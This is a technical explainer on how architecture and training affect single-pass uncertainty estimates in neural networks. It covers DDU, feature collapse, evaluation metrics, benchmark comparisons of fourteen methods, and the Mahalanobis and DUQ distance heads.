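# How Architecture and Training Affect Uncertainty Estimates from a Single Network Pass

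## What a single-pass uncertainty estimate is and why it can vary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A classification network takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. Where errors can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving, the people who rely on the network also need to know which of its answers a human should check. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to give each prediction a number that helps them decide.

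A single-pass method, also called a deterministic uncertainty method, computes an uncertainty estimate from one evaluation of one network with fixed weights. The usual alternative is a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement serves as the estimate. An ensemble of five takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as one network, which explains much of the interest in single-pass methods.

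Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The markings line up with the edge slightly differently each time, and the hundredth reading is as noisy as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. The notes give the example of a classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It will do badly on cats, and more cat photographs would help.

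Whether variability counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the class of model and the set of input measurements, so *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split as a modelling convention. For example, if two mushroom species look identical in photographs, the uncertainty about which one is shown is aleatoric for a network that receives only photographs. Adding spore colour to the inputs removes some of the ambiguity.

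Valdenegro-Toro points out that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth value, so there is no correct figure for a given chest X-ray against which to compare methods. Researchers therefore judge the estimates indirectly, most often by how well they flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training data. A network can give a confident output even when the input is unfamiliar. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The bird may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, in which case most of the probability goes to "cat" instead of being split evenly.

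### From features to a score

A single-pass method has two parts, a feature extractor and an uncertainty head. The feature extractor turns the input into a vector of numbers, called features, which are used to make the final prediction. For example, it might turn a photograph of about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features. The uncertainty head turns the features into an uncertainty score. The simplest head computes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the class probabilities from the softmax, the last step of an ordinary classifier. Other heads measure how far the features are from those of the training examples, or how dense the training examples are in that part of the feature space.

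In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) use both kinds of head together. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian distribution per class to a trained classifier's features for the training data. Low density under these Gaussians indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy serves as the aleatoric estimate. To check that the two scores behave as the definitions require, they trained the same design on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones. The density of the test images rose as the training set grew, while the softmax entropy stayed about the same.

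The score is u(x) = g(f(x)), where f is the feature extractor and g the head, so everything that affects f also affects u. The factors that Gawlikowski and colleagues list are the number and type of layers, the batch size, the learning rate, the length of training, and chance events such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two training runs very rarely end at the same weights. A density head is itself built from the training features, so retraining changes both the new input's features and the training features that the head compares them with.

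The extractor can also discard information that the head needs. Suppose a network learns to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour alone. A red rubber ball receives nearly the same features as a ripe tomato, so no head can tell from those features that the ball is new. Mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones is called feature collapse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace it to the training objective, because a classifier can do better on its training data by exploiting accidental regularities and discarding the rest of the input.

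How much information the extractor discards depends partly on its design. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on Dirty-MNIST and used images of clothing as the OOD inputs. The feature densities of digits and clothes overlapped in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but separated much better in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. A ResNet has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help carry information through the network. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch distances.

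### What one network leaves out

An ensemble offers a precise way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier. Write the entropy of a set of class probabilities as H(p) = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. Average the outputs of all the members and take the entropy of the average: this is the predictive entropy. Then take the entropy of each member's output and average those: this is the mean member entropy, the aleatoric part. The gap between the two is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network, and it measures how much the members disagree. Hence

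predictive entropy = mutual information + mean member entropy.

A two-class problem with three inputs makes the difference visible.

| Input | Outputs of the networks | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| B | all (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C | half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.5, 0.5) | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |

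The averaged output is an even split for both A and B, so the predictive entropy of each is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Every network gives an even split on B, which indicates that the input is ambiguous, whereas on A half of the networks put nearly all their probability on one class and the other half put it on the opposite class. Someone with only one of these networks would see an entropy of 0.056 for A and 0.693 for B, and would conclude that A is the safe case.

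Retraining on the same data with the same code can change the entropy for input C from 0.056 to 0.693. Mukhoti and colleagues observed this pattern with five softmax networks on a toy problem in the 2021 version of their paper. The entropy was reliably high only for ambiguous inputs within the range of the training data. For OOD inputs, it could be low or high, depending on the network.

Proposition 5.2 in the 2023 version generalizes the contrast between A and B. Suppose two inputs have equal predictive entropy, but the ensemble assigns the first a mutual information higher by δ. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and mean member entropy, so the first input's mean member entropy must be lower by δ. At least one member's entropy must then be lower by at least δ, so that member ranks the first input as less uncertain, while the ensemble's mutual information ranks it as more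 uncertain. If the predictive entropies differ by up to ε, the guaranteed gap shrinks to δ − ε, and the result no longer guarantees a reversal once ε exceeds δ.

Every network in the table misranks A and B, but the proposition implies only that some networks do, and it can't be used to tell in advance which ones. It also uses the ensemble's mutual information as the reference. Mukhoti and colleagues justify that choice on the grounds that mutual information has worked well in experiments, and they acknowledge that some architectures may behave differently.

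The result applies to softmax entropy but not to feature density. Density does not appear in the decomposition, so no similar averaging argument shows that some network must misrank A and B by density. Mukhoti and colleagues use the proposition as a reason to add a density head. That head's weakness is feature collapse, and experiments are needed to determine whether it occurs in a given network.

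### Three meanings of "sensitive"

The claim that single-pass estimates are sensitive to the network can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

In the most literal sense, an estimate varies when retraining the network changes the score of an individual input. The new run may use either the same data with a new random seed or a fresh sample of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) measures these two sources of variation separately by training one ensemble on the full training set and further ensembles on resampled versions of it.

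For density heads, raw scores can change much more than the relative positions of the inputs. For instance, doubling the value of each of 512 features leaves those positions the same but lowers every log-density by 512 × ln 2, or about 355. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, log-densities ran from roughly −200 to 100 in LeNet and from 1,000 to 3,000 in VGG-16. Comparing an input's scores across networks only makes sense after converting them to ranks or to another scale based on familiar data.

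"Sensitive" can also mean that a method's benchmark result changes with the network. The usual benchmark figure is the AUROC, here the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can stay the same even when individual scores change. Suppose two familiar inputs score 1 and 2, two OOD inputs score 3 and 4, and retraining swaps the scores within each pair. All four scores change, but the AUROC is 1 both times. An operator who rejects everything that scores above 3.5 would still accept a different OOD input after each run.

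Most published seed-to-seed figures are aggregates of this kind. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports them for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On OOD images close to the training data, DDU's result had a standard deviation of 0.001 over three seeds, compared with 0.009 for an evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. On more distant OOD images, the figures were 0.002 and 0.027. Three seeds give only a rough standard deviation, and a steady average does not show how much the scores of individual images changed. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) reports a related gap for ensembles of networks that map one function to another. The ensembles characterised the overall error accurately but gave unreliable uncertainty estimates for individual input functions.

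The remaining meaning is that the ranking of methods changes, rather than every method improving or worsening together. Mukhoti and colleagues found such a case when they trained three designs on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and used ImageNet-O as the source of OOD images. DDU reached an AUROC of 0.713 on a ResNet-50 and 0.731 on a wider ResNet, ahead of the 0.624 and 0.648 that three-network ensembles achieved with mutual information. On VGG-16, DDU fell to 0.543, hardly better than chance, while the ensemble reached 0.606, so choosing a method from the ResNet results would have meant using the weaker one on VGG-16. However, the VGG-16 lacked both spectral normalisation and residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

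### Where the claim comes from

The claim that single-pass uncertainty estimates are sensitive to architecture and training is older than most of the evidence for it. Gawlikowski and colleagues end their review of single-network methods by warning that these methods rely on a "single opinion" and can therefore become very sensitive to the architecture, training procedure and training data. They cite no experiment to support this. In a table comparing families of methods, they rate the sensitivity of single deterministic networks to initialisation and training parameters as "High (in general)", and that of Bayesian methods, ensembles and test-time augmentation as low. According to the caption, the ratings are relative and reflect the general idea behind each family.

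This reasoning is plausible, because training runs end at different networks and a single network can't show how much they vary. But it doesn't indicate how large the effect is, and the table's ratings don't follow it consistently. Test-time augmentation receives the low rating even though it also depends on a single set of weights, since it runs several altered copies of an input through one trained network.

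By July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg had cited Postels and colleagues as warning that the reliability of single-pass uncertainty estimates depends on the network's architecture and training. The cited paper is important, mainly for its tests under gradual changes in the data, but it only partly supports this claim.

To compare methods fairly, Postels and colleagues gave every method the same backbone, or underlying network, within each task. They used a ResNet-50 for image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a plain network with three hidden layers for the smaller MNIST and FashionMNIST experiments, and a dilated ResNet for labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. The architecture changes between tasks, but the data change too, so the results can't isolate the effect of architecture. The supplement's training details list a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, possibly a second architecture, but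 the paper reports no comparison between it and the ResNet-50.

The paper deliberately varies the strength of the regularisation, the constraint that each method places on its features to prevent collapse. The supplement concludes that this strength has no influence on the results for methods that try to preserve distances. Other training settings differ between methods, but the paper does not test their effects. On MNIST, for instance, DDU used the Adam optimiser, while SNGP, which replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, used stochastic gradient descent, so a difference in their results could come from the method or from the optimiser.

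Two other passages in the supplement relate to the claim. The first is a table of architecture constraints, which lists residual layers as a requirement for SNGP and DDU, and batch normalisation as a requirement for a third method, PostNet. The table doesn't measure what happens when these requirements aren't met. The second is a short derivation, presented as intuition. A full account of the features would average over all the networks that training could have produced, but a single-pass method fixes the weights at one value and so leaves out that variation. This is the "single opinion" argument in mathematical form. Postels and colleagues use it to explain why the scores track errors poorly, but they don't test it by retraining on different architectures.

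Only experiments that change the network while keeping the method and data fixed give direct evidence of how architecture affects uncertainty estimates. The ImageNet comparison between the ResNets and VGG-16 nearly meets this condition.

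## Deciding what the estimate must do

Whether a new architecture makes an uncertainty estimate better or worse depends on what the estimate is for. Take a network that reads chest X-rays. A hospital might want its uncertainty score to do any of four jobs:

- reject unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a type of scanner that was missing from the training data (OOD detection);
- pass to a radiologist the X-rays that the network is likely to misread (abstention, also called selective prediction);
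- choose which unlabelled X-rays a radiologist should label for the next round of training (active learning);
- find the X-rays with high regret, where the network's expected loss is well above the lowest that any predictor could achieve.

An uncertainty estimate can only be called reliable for a specific decision. For example, a blurred X-ray from the usual scanner may be similar to the training data but easy to misread, and no better network could read it more accurately. A good score for abstention should rank this image high, but a good score for OOD detection or regret should not.

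### Measuring success

AUROC and FPR95 both measure OOD detection. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. For example, if 20 familiar images have uncertainty scores of 1 to 20 and four OOD images score 5.5, 18.5, 25 and 30, the OOD images outscore 5, 18, 20 and 20 of the familiar ones. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 63 of the 80 possible pairs of one OOD and one familiar image, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A threshold of 19 accepts 95% of the familiar images and two of the four OOD images, so the FPR95 is 50%.

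Some papers, including *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the opposite convention. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and report the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. In the example, that threshold must catch all four OOD images, and it also rejects 15 of the 20 familiar ones, or 75%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) applies to scores that are meant as probabilities. It sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

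ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a network is right on 80 of the 100 images to which it gives 90% confidence, that group has a gap of 0.10. A low ECE does not make a score useful for abstention. A network that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence gives no hint about which images to reject.

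The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A prediction of (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.08 if the first class is correct and 1.28 if the second is. Lower is better, and the score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell classes apart.

The usual tool for abstention is the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the network answers, starting with those it is least uncertain about, and risk is the average loss on those answers. The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a network gets one of four inputs wrong. If the wrong answer has the highest uncertainty, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with an average of 0.06. If the wrong answer has the lowest uncertainty, the error rates are 1, 1/2,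 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of 0.52.

A more accurate network has a smaller area even if its uncertainty score is no better. To separate accuracy from the quality of the score, researchers often rescale the area so that the best possible ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The bad ordering in the example then gets 2.4, much worse than random. Replacing the loss with the regret gives a regret–coverage curve, and researchers can rescale its area in the same way.

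### The best possible score for each task

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* sets out, in one notation, the score that would be optimal for each task if everything about the data were known.

| Task | Optimal score | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | density of OOD inputs divided by density of familiar inputs | AUROC, FPR95 |
| Abstention | total risk, T | area under the risk–coverage curve |
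| Finding regret | excess risk, E | area under the regret–coverage curve |
| Choosing data to label | expected error reduction | accuracy averaged over rounds of labelling |

The density ratio is optimal for OOD detection by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among detectors that reject the same fraction of familiar inputs, the one that rejects inputs where the ratio is highest catches the most OOD inputs. DDU's density head estimates only the denominator, the density of familiar inputs, and does so in feature space. Its ranking can match the optimal one if OOD inputs are spread evenly over that space, but there is no general reason to expect that.

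For abstention, the best inputs to drop are those with the highest expected loss. This total risk has two parts,

T(x) = A(x) + E(x),

where A is the loss that even the best possible predictor would incur and E is the regret. Under the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, A is the entropy of the true class probabilities p. E is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the network's probabilities q, Σ p ln(p/q). Under the Brier score, E is Σ (q − p)².

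No score is optimal for both abstention and finding regret, and two images are enough to prove it. The first image is truly ambiguous, with even odds of cat and dog, and the network predicts even odds, so A is 0.69 nats and E is 0. The second is clearly a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60 nats. Abstention requires rejecting the ambiguous image first, because its A + E is higher (0.69 against 0.60), while finding regret requires rejecting the clear image first, because its E is higher.

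An operator who wants to limit both risk and regret should rank inputs by (1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between 1/2 (the ranking for abstention) and 1 (the ranking for regret). The density ratio is not part of this family, because it doesn't depend on the labels or the network. Noisier labels, for example, would raise the risk but leave the ratio unchanged.

Expected error reduction is the average drop in error over the whole test distribution after someone labels one more input and retrains the network. An odd image with high regret can have almost no value as a training example if nothing else resembles it. Computing this reduction exactly would mean retraining for every candidate and every possible label, so people use approximations such as mutual information. For an ideal Bayesian model, mutual information also equals the expected regret under the log loss, but not under other losses.

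The paper tests how far the optimal rules diverge on a one-dimensional regression problem where every quantity is known. One region has a fast-changing target, another has sparse training data and a third has heavy noise. Each rule selects its top 20% of inputs. The abstention and regret selections have an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.26. Abstention's overlap with each of the other rules is at most 0.01, and no remaining pair overlaps by more than 0.35. The problem was designed to make the rules diverge, so the results show that they can differ this much but provide little evidence of how often they do.

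### How fourteen methods rank on each task

Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets with one label per image do not provide. The benchmark in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore uses datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treats the distribution of their answers as the truth. The main one is CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The others are DCIC, a suite of eight image collections of subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age.

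The researchers ranked fourteen methods on each task and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10H, the regret ranking correlated with the OOD ranking at 0.18 for near OOD images (CIFAR-100) and 0.04 for far ones, such as house numbers and textures. The regret rankings from two training seeds correlated at 0.93, so random variation between runs does not explain the mismatch.

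With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a moderate relationship remains possible. The correlations also depend on the loss and the dataset. Under the zero–one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is right, the CIFAR-10H correlations rise to 0.53 and 0.34. The median correlation on DCIC is 0.21, excluding three datasets with unstable rankings. On APPA-REAL, the correlation is 0.64 for near OOD images and 0.47 for far ones. An OOD result is therefore weak evidence about regret on most of these datasets.

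Abstention is a much better guide to regret. The two rankings correlate at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, where the images with the highest risk are almost always those with the highest regret. On one of the tree datasets, where regret is only 23% of total risk, the correlation falls to 0.25. With single-label data, an abstention test is a reasonable stand-in for regret if the labels are mostly unambiguous, but not if experts often disagree.

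On DCIC, even the true regret was a poor guide to labelling. When the network trained on the full distribution of human answers, choosing labels by the true regret gave an average accuracy within 3% of random choice. When it trained on one label per image, choosing this way did worse than random on six of seven datasets. On APPA-REAL, the true regret beat random choice for every method.

### What the benchmark shows about single-pass methods

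Five of the fourteen methods are single-pass: DDU, SNGP, evidential networks, PostNet and NatPN. The last two use feature densities to set an evidential output. The table gives the five methods' CIFAR-10 results, with ranks out of fourteen in brackets and a five-network ensemble for comparison. Higher is better for far OOD and labelling, and lower is better for the rescaled areas.

| Method | Far OOD, AUROC | Abstention, log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, zero–one loss | Labelling, accuracy |
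|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 0.935 (1) | 0.479 (5) | 0.438 (5) | 0.089 (1) | 0.673 (13) |
| SNGP | 0.852 (11) | 0.481 (6) | 0.370 (3) | 0.888 (11) | 0.731 (10) |
| Evidential | 0.891 (6) | 0.058 (1) | 0.153 (1) | 0.093 (2) | 0.807 (3) |
| PostNet | 0.888 (7) | 0.602 (13) | 0.576 (13) | 0.155 (3) | 0.708 (12) |
| NatPN | 0.219 (14) | 1.716 (14) | 1.858 (14) | 2.862 (14) | 0.725 (11) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.929 (2) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) | 0.347 (6) | 0.831 (1) |

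DDU is the best of the fourteen methods at spotting far OOD images but nearly the worst at choosing data to label. Each method retrains its own network, so part of the labelling result may come from how well that network learns from small training sets. But even with DDU's own network, choosing data by density scored 0.673, while choosing by softmax entropy scored 0.733.

The evidential network's first place for rescaled regret area under the log loss can mislead. Its score orders the images well, but its predictions are so poor under that loss that its regret area before rescaling is 0.814, the largest of the fourteen, compared with 0.112 for the smallest. Under the Brier score, it ranks thirteenth for rescaled regret area. An operator still incurs the losses that remain after rejection, so the unscaled area matters as much as the ordering.

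NatPN's AUROC of 0.219 is far below chance. In about 78% of pairs, it gave the familiar image a higher uncertainty score than the OOD one. Reversing the score would fix the result on that test, but an operator would need OOD examples to know that it needed reversing.

The DCIC networks are ResNet-18s that start from ImageNet weights, whereas the CIFAR-10 ones are trained from scratch. DDU again has the highest mean AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but it ranks fourteenth of fifteen on regret. Its rescaled area there is 0.949, hardly better than a random ordering, so its OOD result would have been a poor reason to use it for finding regret.

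DCIC also shows how the form of the labels affects the ranking of methods, because the researchers trained every method twice on the same images with the same architecture and changed only the labels. With one label per image, the evidential network had the lowest regret area on seven of the eight datasets, and SNGP ranked second on average. When the training target was the full distribution of human answers, the evidential network was best on none of the datasets and ranked sixth on average, while SNGP fell to tenth.

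On APPA-REAL, DDU went from first to last at far OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.223. All methods there used the same features from a frozen ResNet-101 and trained only a small network on top. A simple classifier on these features separated the faces from the far OOD images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. It had the advantage of training on examples of both, but its success means that the frozen features contained the necessary information and that DDU lost or misused it at a later stage.

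It would be tempting to blame the architecture for DDU's fall, but the benchmark uses only one architecture per dataset. The data, the task and the pretraining all changed along with the network, so the results cannot separate their effects. There are other limits:

- Most results rest on three seeds, and those on APPA-REAL on five.
- On DCIC, DDU, the evidential network and the ensemble used a different optimiser from the rest, which could affect their ranks.
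- The measured regret includes errors that more data would not fix, such as those due to a network that is too small or badly optimised, so it is broader than epistemic uncertainty as defined here.

In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, mean regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000, so more labeled data can remove a large part of it.

### Earlier and parallel evidence from ImageNet

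Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already found that methods specialise. They applied eighteen methods to the same pretrained ResNet-50, training each for 50 epochs on ImageNet with five seeds. Their OOD inputs were ImageNet photographs with mild artificial corruption. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distances to the training classes in several layers, detected these inputs best. It was also the only method with a detector trained on corruptions of that severity, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. On uncorrupted images, its score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

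DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.713 for DDU on a ResNet-50, ahead of an ensemble, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. DDU's two scores are close, so its lower ranking mostly reflects how well the competitors did. The tasks also differed, since this test used corrupted photographs of familiar objects and ImageNet-O has photographs of new objects. The comparison also favoured some competitors, because Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning the output of ensembles, evidential networks and similar methods into a score and kept the best, while DDU had one fixed score for OOD detection.

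Evidential networks and PostNet were the best at giving their errors higher uncertainty scores than their correct answers. They lost this advantage when abstention was measured by accuracy on the answered images, because they were less accurate to begin with. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with one number, was no better than an ordinary softmax at ranking errors above correct answers, but it had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE).

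The two benchmarks disagree about how to interpret correlated estimates. Twelve methods in the ImageNet study produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and the two correlated at 0.78 or more for every method. Mucsányi and colleagues take this as a failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that the true quantities can also be correlated, and puts their correlation at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. That is a good objection for CIFAR-10, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, so the estimates there seem to be more correlated than they should be.

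They also repeated their tests on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture, WideResNet. In nine of thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods correlated with the ImageNet ranking at 0.5 or less. A method chosen from CIFAR-10 results may therefore fail on larger images, although this comparison, too, changes the network and the data together.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs many methods under one protocol, and a benchmark on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and tabular data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, an ordinary single network was highly competitive at abstention, but a deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat it at far OOD detection. Evidential networks and PostNet were among the worst at both. These results can be consistent with the evidential network's first place on CIFAR-10H, because the ImageNet test measured accuracy after rejection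 without correcting for how accurate each network was. The two benchmarks are not fully independent, because the CIFAR-10H study used the library's implementations and many of its trained networks.

In choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label, DUQ, a single-pass method based on distances to class centres, came close to the ensembles. Much of the ensembles' lead came from better predictions, since even with randomly chosen images they matched an ordinary network that chose images by uncertainty. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, which is surprising if the purpose of labelling is to reduce ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2026) had found that an epistemic score consistently worked best. That score, based on the zero–one loss, counts only disagreement about which class is most likely. Such disagreement tends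 to occur near the boundary between classes, where total uncertainty is also high, so the two scores may both work well because they select similar images.

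## Choosing a distance or density estimator

When the main concern is unfamiliar inputs, several uncertainty heads can measure how far an input's features lie from the training features. The Mahalanobis score and DDU use the features of an already trained network. DUQ, SNGP and DUE replace the softmax layer and train together with the feature extractor, so they also influence the features. In the formulas below, z = f(x) is the feature vector of input x, and c is a class.

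### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis score for neural networks comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). After ordinary training, one more pass over the training set gives the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix C, which describes how the features spread around their class means. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest mean:

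M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Using the inverse covariance expresses distance in units of the features' spread. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, a shift of 1 in the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 100.

A network might have a single feature, class means of 0 and 4, and a variance of 1. If the extractor maps an unfamiliar input to 10, its squared distance from the nearest mean is 36. Hardly any training point scores that high, so almost any threshold catches the input. If a different extractor maps the same input to 0.1, the squared distance is 0.01, which is lower than the scores of about 92% of the training points. A threshold low enough to reject it would also reject most familiar inputs. The distance formula is the same in both cases, so the different result comes from the feature extractor. Every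 other head in this section can also miss an unfamiliar input if the extractor maps it close to familiar ones.

Even without collapse, the score can fail if the features violate its assumptions. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) states that the score assumes each class's features follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance. If two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 9, the shared estimate is 5, and an input 4 away from either mean scores 16/5, or 3.2. With the nearby class's own variance, it would score 16 near the tight class and 1.8 near the broad one. The shared covariance therefore leads to missed detections near tight classes and false alarms near broad ones.

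A class's features are not normally distributed if, for example, they form two separate clusters. The mean may then lie in the gap between the clusters, where an unfamiliar input would get the best possible score. *Mahalanobis++* also found that the lengths of real feature vectors vary in ways the fitted Gaussians do not reproduce, which harms detection.

The original procedure also computes a score at every layer, nudges the pixels of each input slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, and combines the layers' scores with a weighted sum. A logistic regression learns the weights from a mixture of familiar and OOD examples (*Igeood*, 2022). An operator who lacks OOD examples can't reproduce that step, and results that use it may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. Later work often uses only one layer and leaves the pixels unchanged, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution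 Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does. Two papers may therefore report different scores under the same name.

*Igeood* also points out that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, in which case implementations use a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the training features never vary. An input that differs from the training data only in such a direction is therefore scored as ordinary, even though nothing like it occurred in training.

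### One density for each class

DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and the usual cross-entropy loss. Its density head then gives each class a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix C_c, instead of one shared by all classes:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, C_c),

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. Mukhoti and colleagues advise trusting the softmax entropy, DDU's aleatoric estimate, only where this density is high.

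With equal class shares in the one-feature example, the log-density is −19.6 at 10 and −1.6 at 0.1, so DDU catches the input at 10 and misses the one at 0.1, as the Mahalanobis score does. The two methods differ at 2 and −2, which both have a squared distance of 4 from the nearest mean. An input at 2 lies halfway between the classes, and a softmax layer that matched these Gaussians would assign both classes equal probability. An input at −2 lies beyond the first class, and the same layer would assign that class a probability close to 1. The log-densities are similar, at −2.9 and −3.6, but the softmax entropy is high only at 2, which identifies that input as the ambiguous one.

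The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep it because the two components have different objectives. A softmax layer gives well-calibrated predictions when it maximises log p(y | z), the log-probability of the labels given the features, whereas a density estimator works best when it maximises log q(z), the log-density of the features. A mixture with one Gaussian per class might not be able to maximise both.

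Separate covariances let the classes differ in spread, but each is estimated from less data. The Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR experiments, has 640 features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors has a rank of at most 499, so a 640 × 640 matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, but the score then very heavily penalises departures in directions where the training features don't vary. A pseudo-inverse ignores those departures. The choice between the two methods can change which inputs the head rejects.

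Mukhoti and colleagues compared shared and separate covariances on CIFAR and ImageNet. Separate covariances gave clearly better OOD detection except when the OOD images came from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A user can repeat this comparison with little compute, since both heads work on the same trained network.

Storing a covariance matrix for each class also takes a lot of memory. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the 1,000 ImageNet classes require about 4.2 billion covariance entries, more than 100 times the number of weights in the network. At four bytes each, the entries take up 17 gigabytes. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, considered such density models too demanding for ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues did run DDU on ImageNet, so the memory requirement is not prohibitive, but it could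 rule out use on a small device.

### Learned centroids

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced DUQ, which learns a centre, or centroid, for each class during training. For each class, it computes a kernel value between 0 and 1:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the centroid, n is the centroid's length as a list of numbers, and σ is the length scale. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty is 1 − max_c K_c. The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

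L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)],

where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The centroids follow a moving average of the features of their class. With a typical momentum of 0.999, each batch moves a centroid about a thousandth of the way to the batch's mean.

This loss does not determine where unfamiliar inputs go, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty,

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²,

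which discourages the output from being either too steep or too flat around the training inputs. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee. An image has thousands of pixels, and the penalty doesn't affect changes at right angles to the gradient, so collapse remains mathematically possible.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, DUQ's AUROC rose from 0.861 without the penalty to 0.927 with λ = 0.5, which took it from below to above an ordinary softmax network's 0.906. On FashionMNIST with MNIST as the OOD set, the same λ lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.932, while λ = 0.05 raised it to 0.955.

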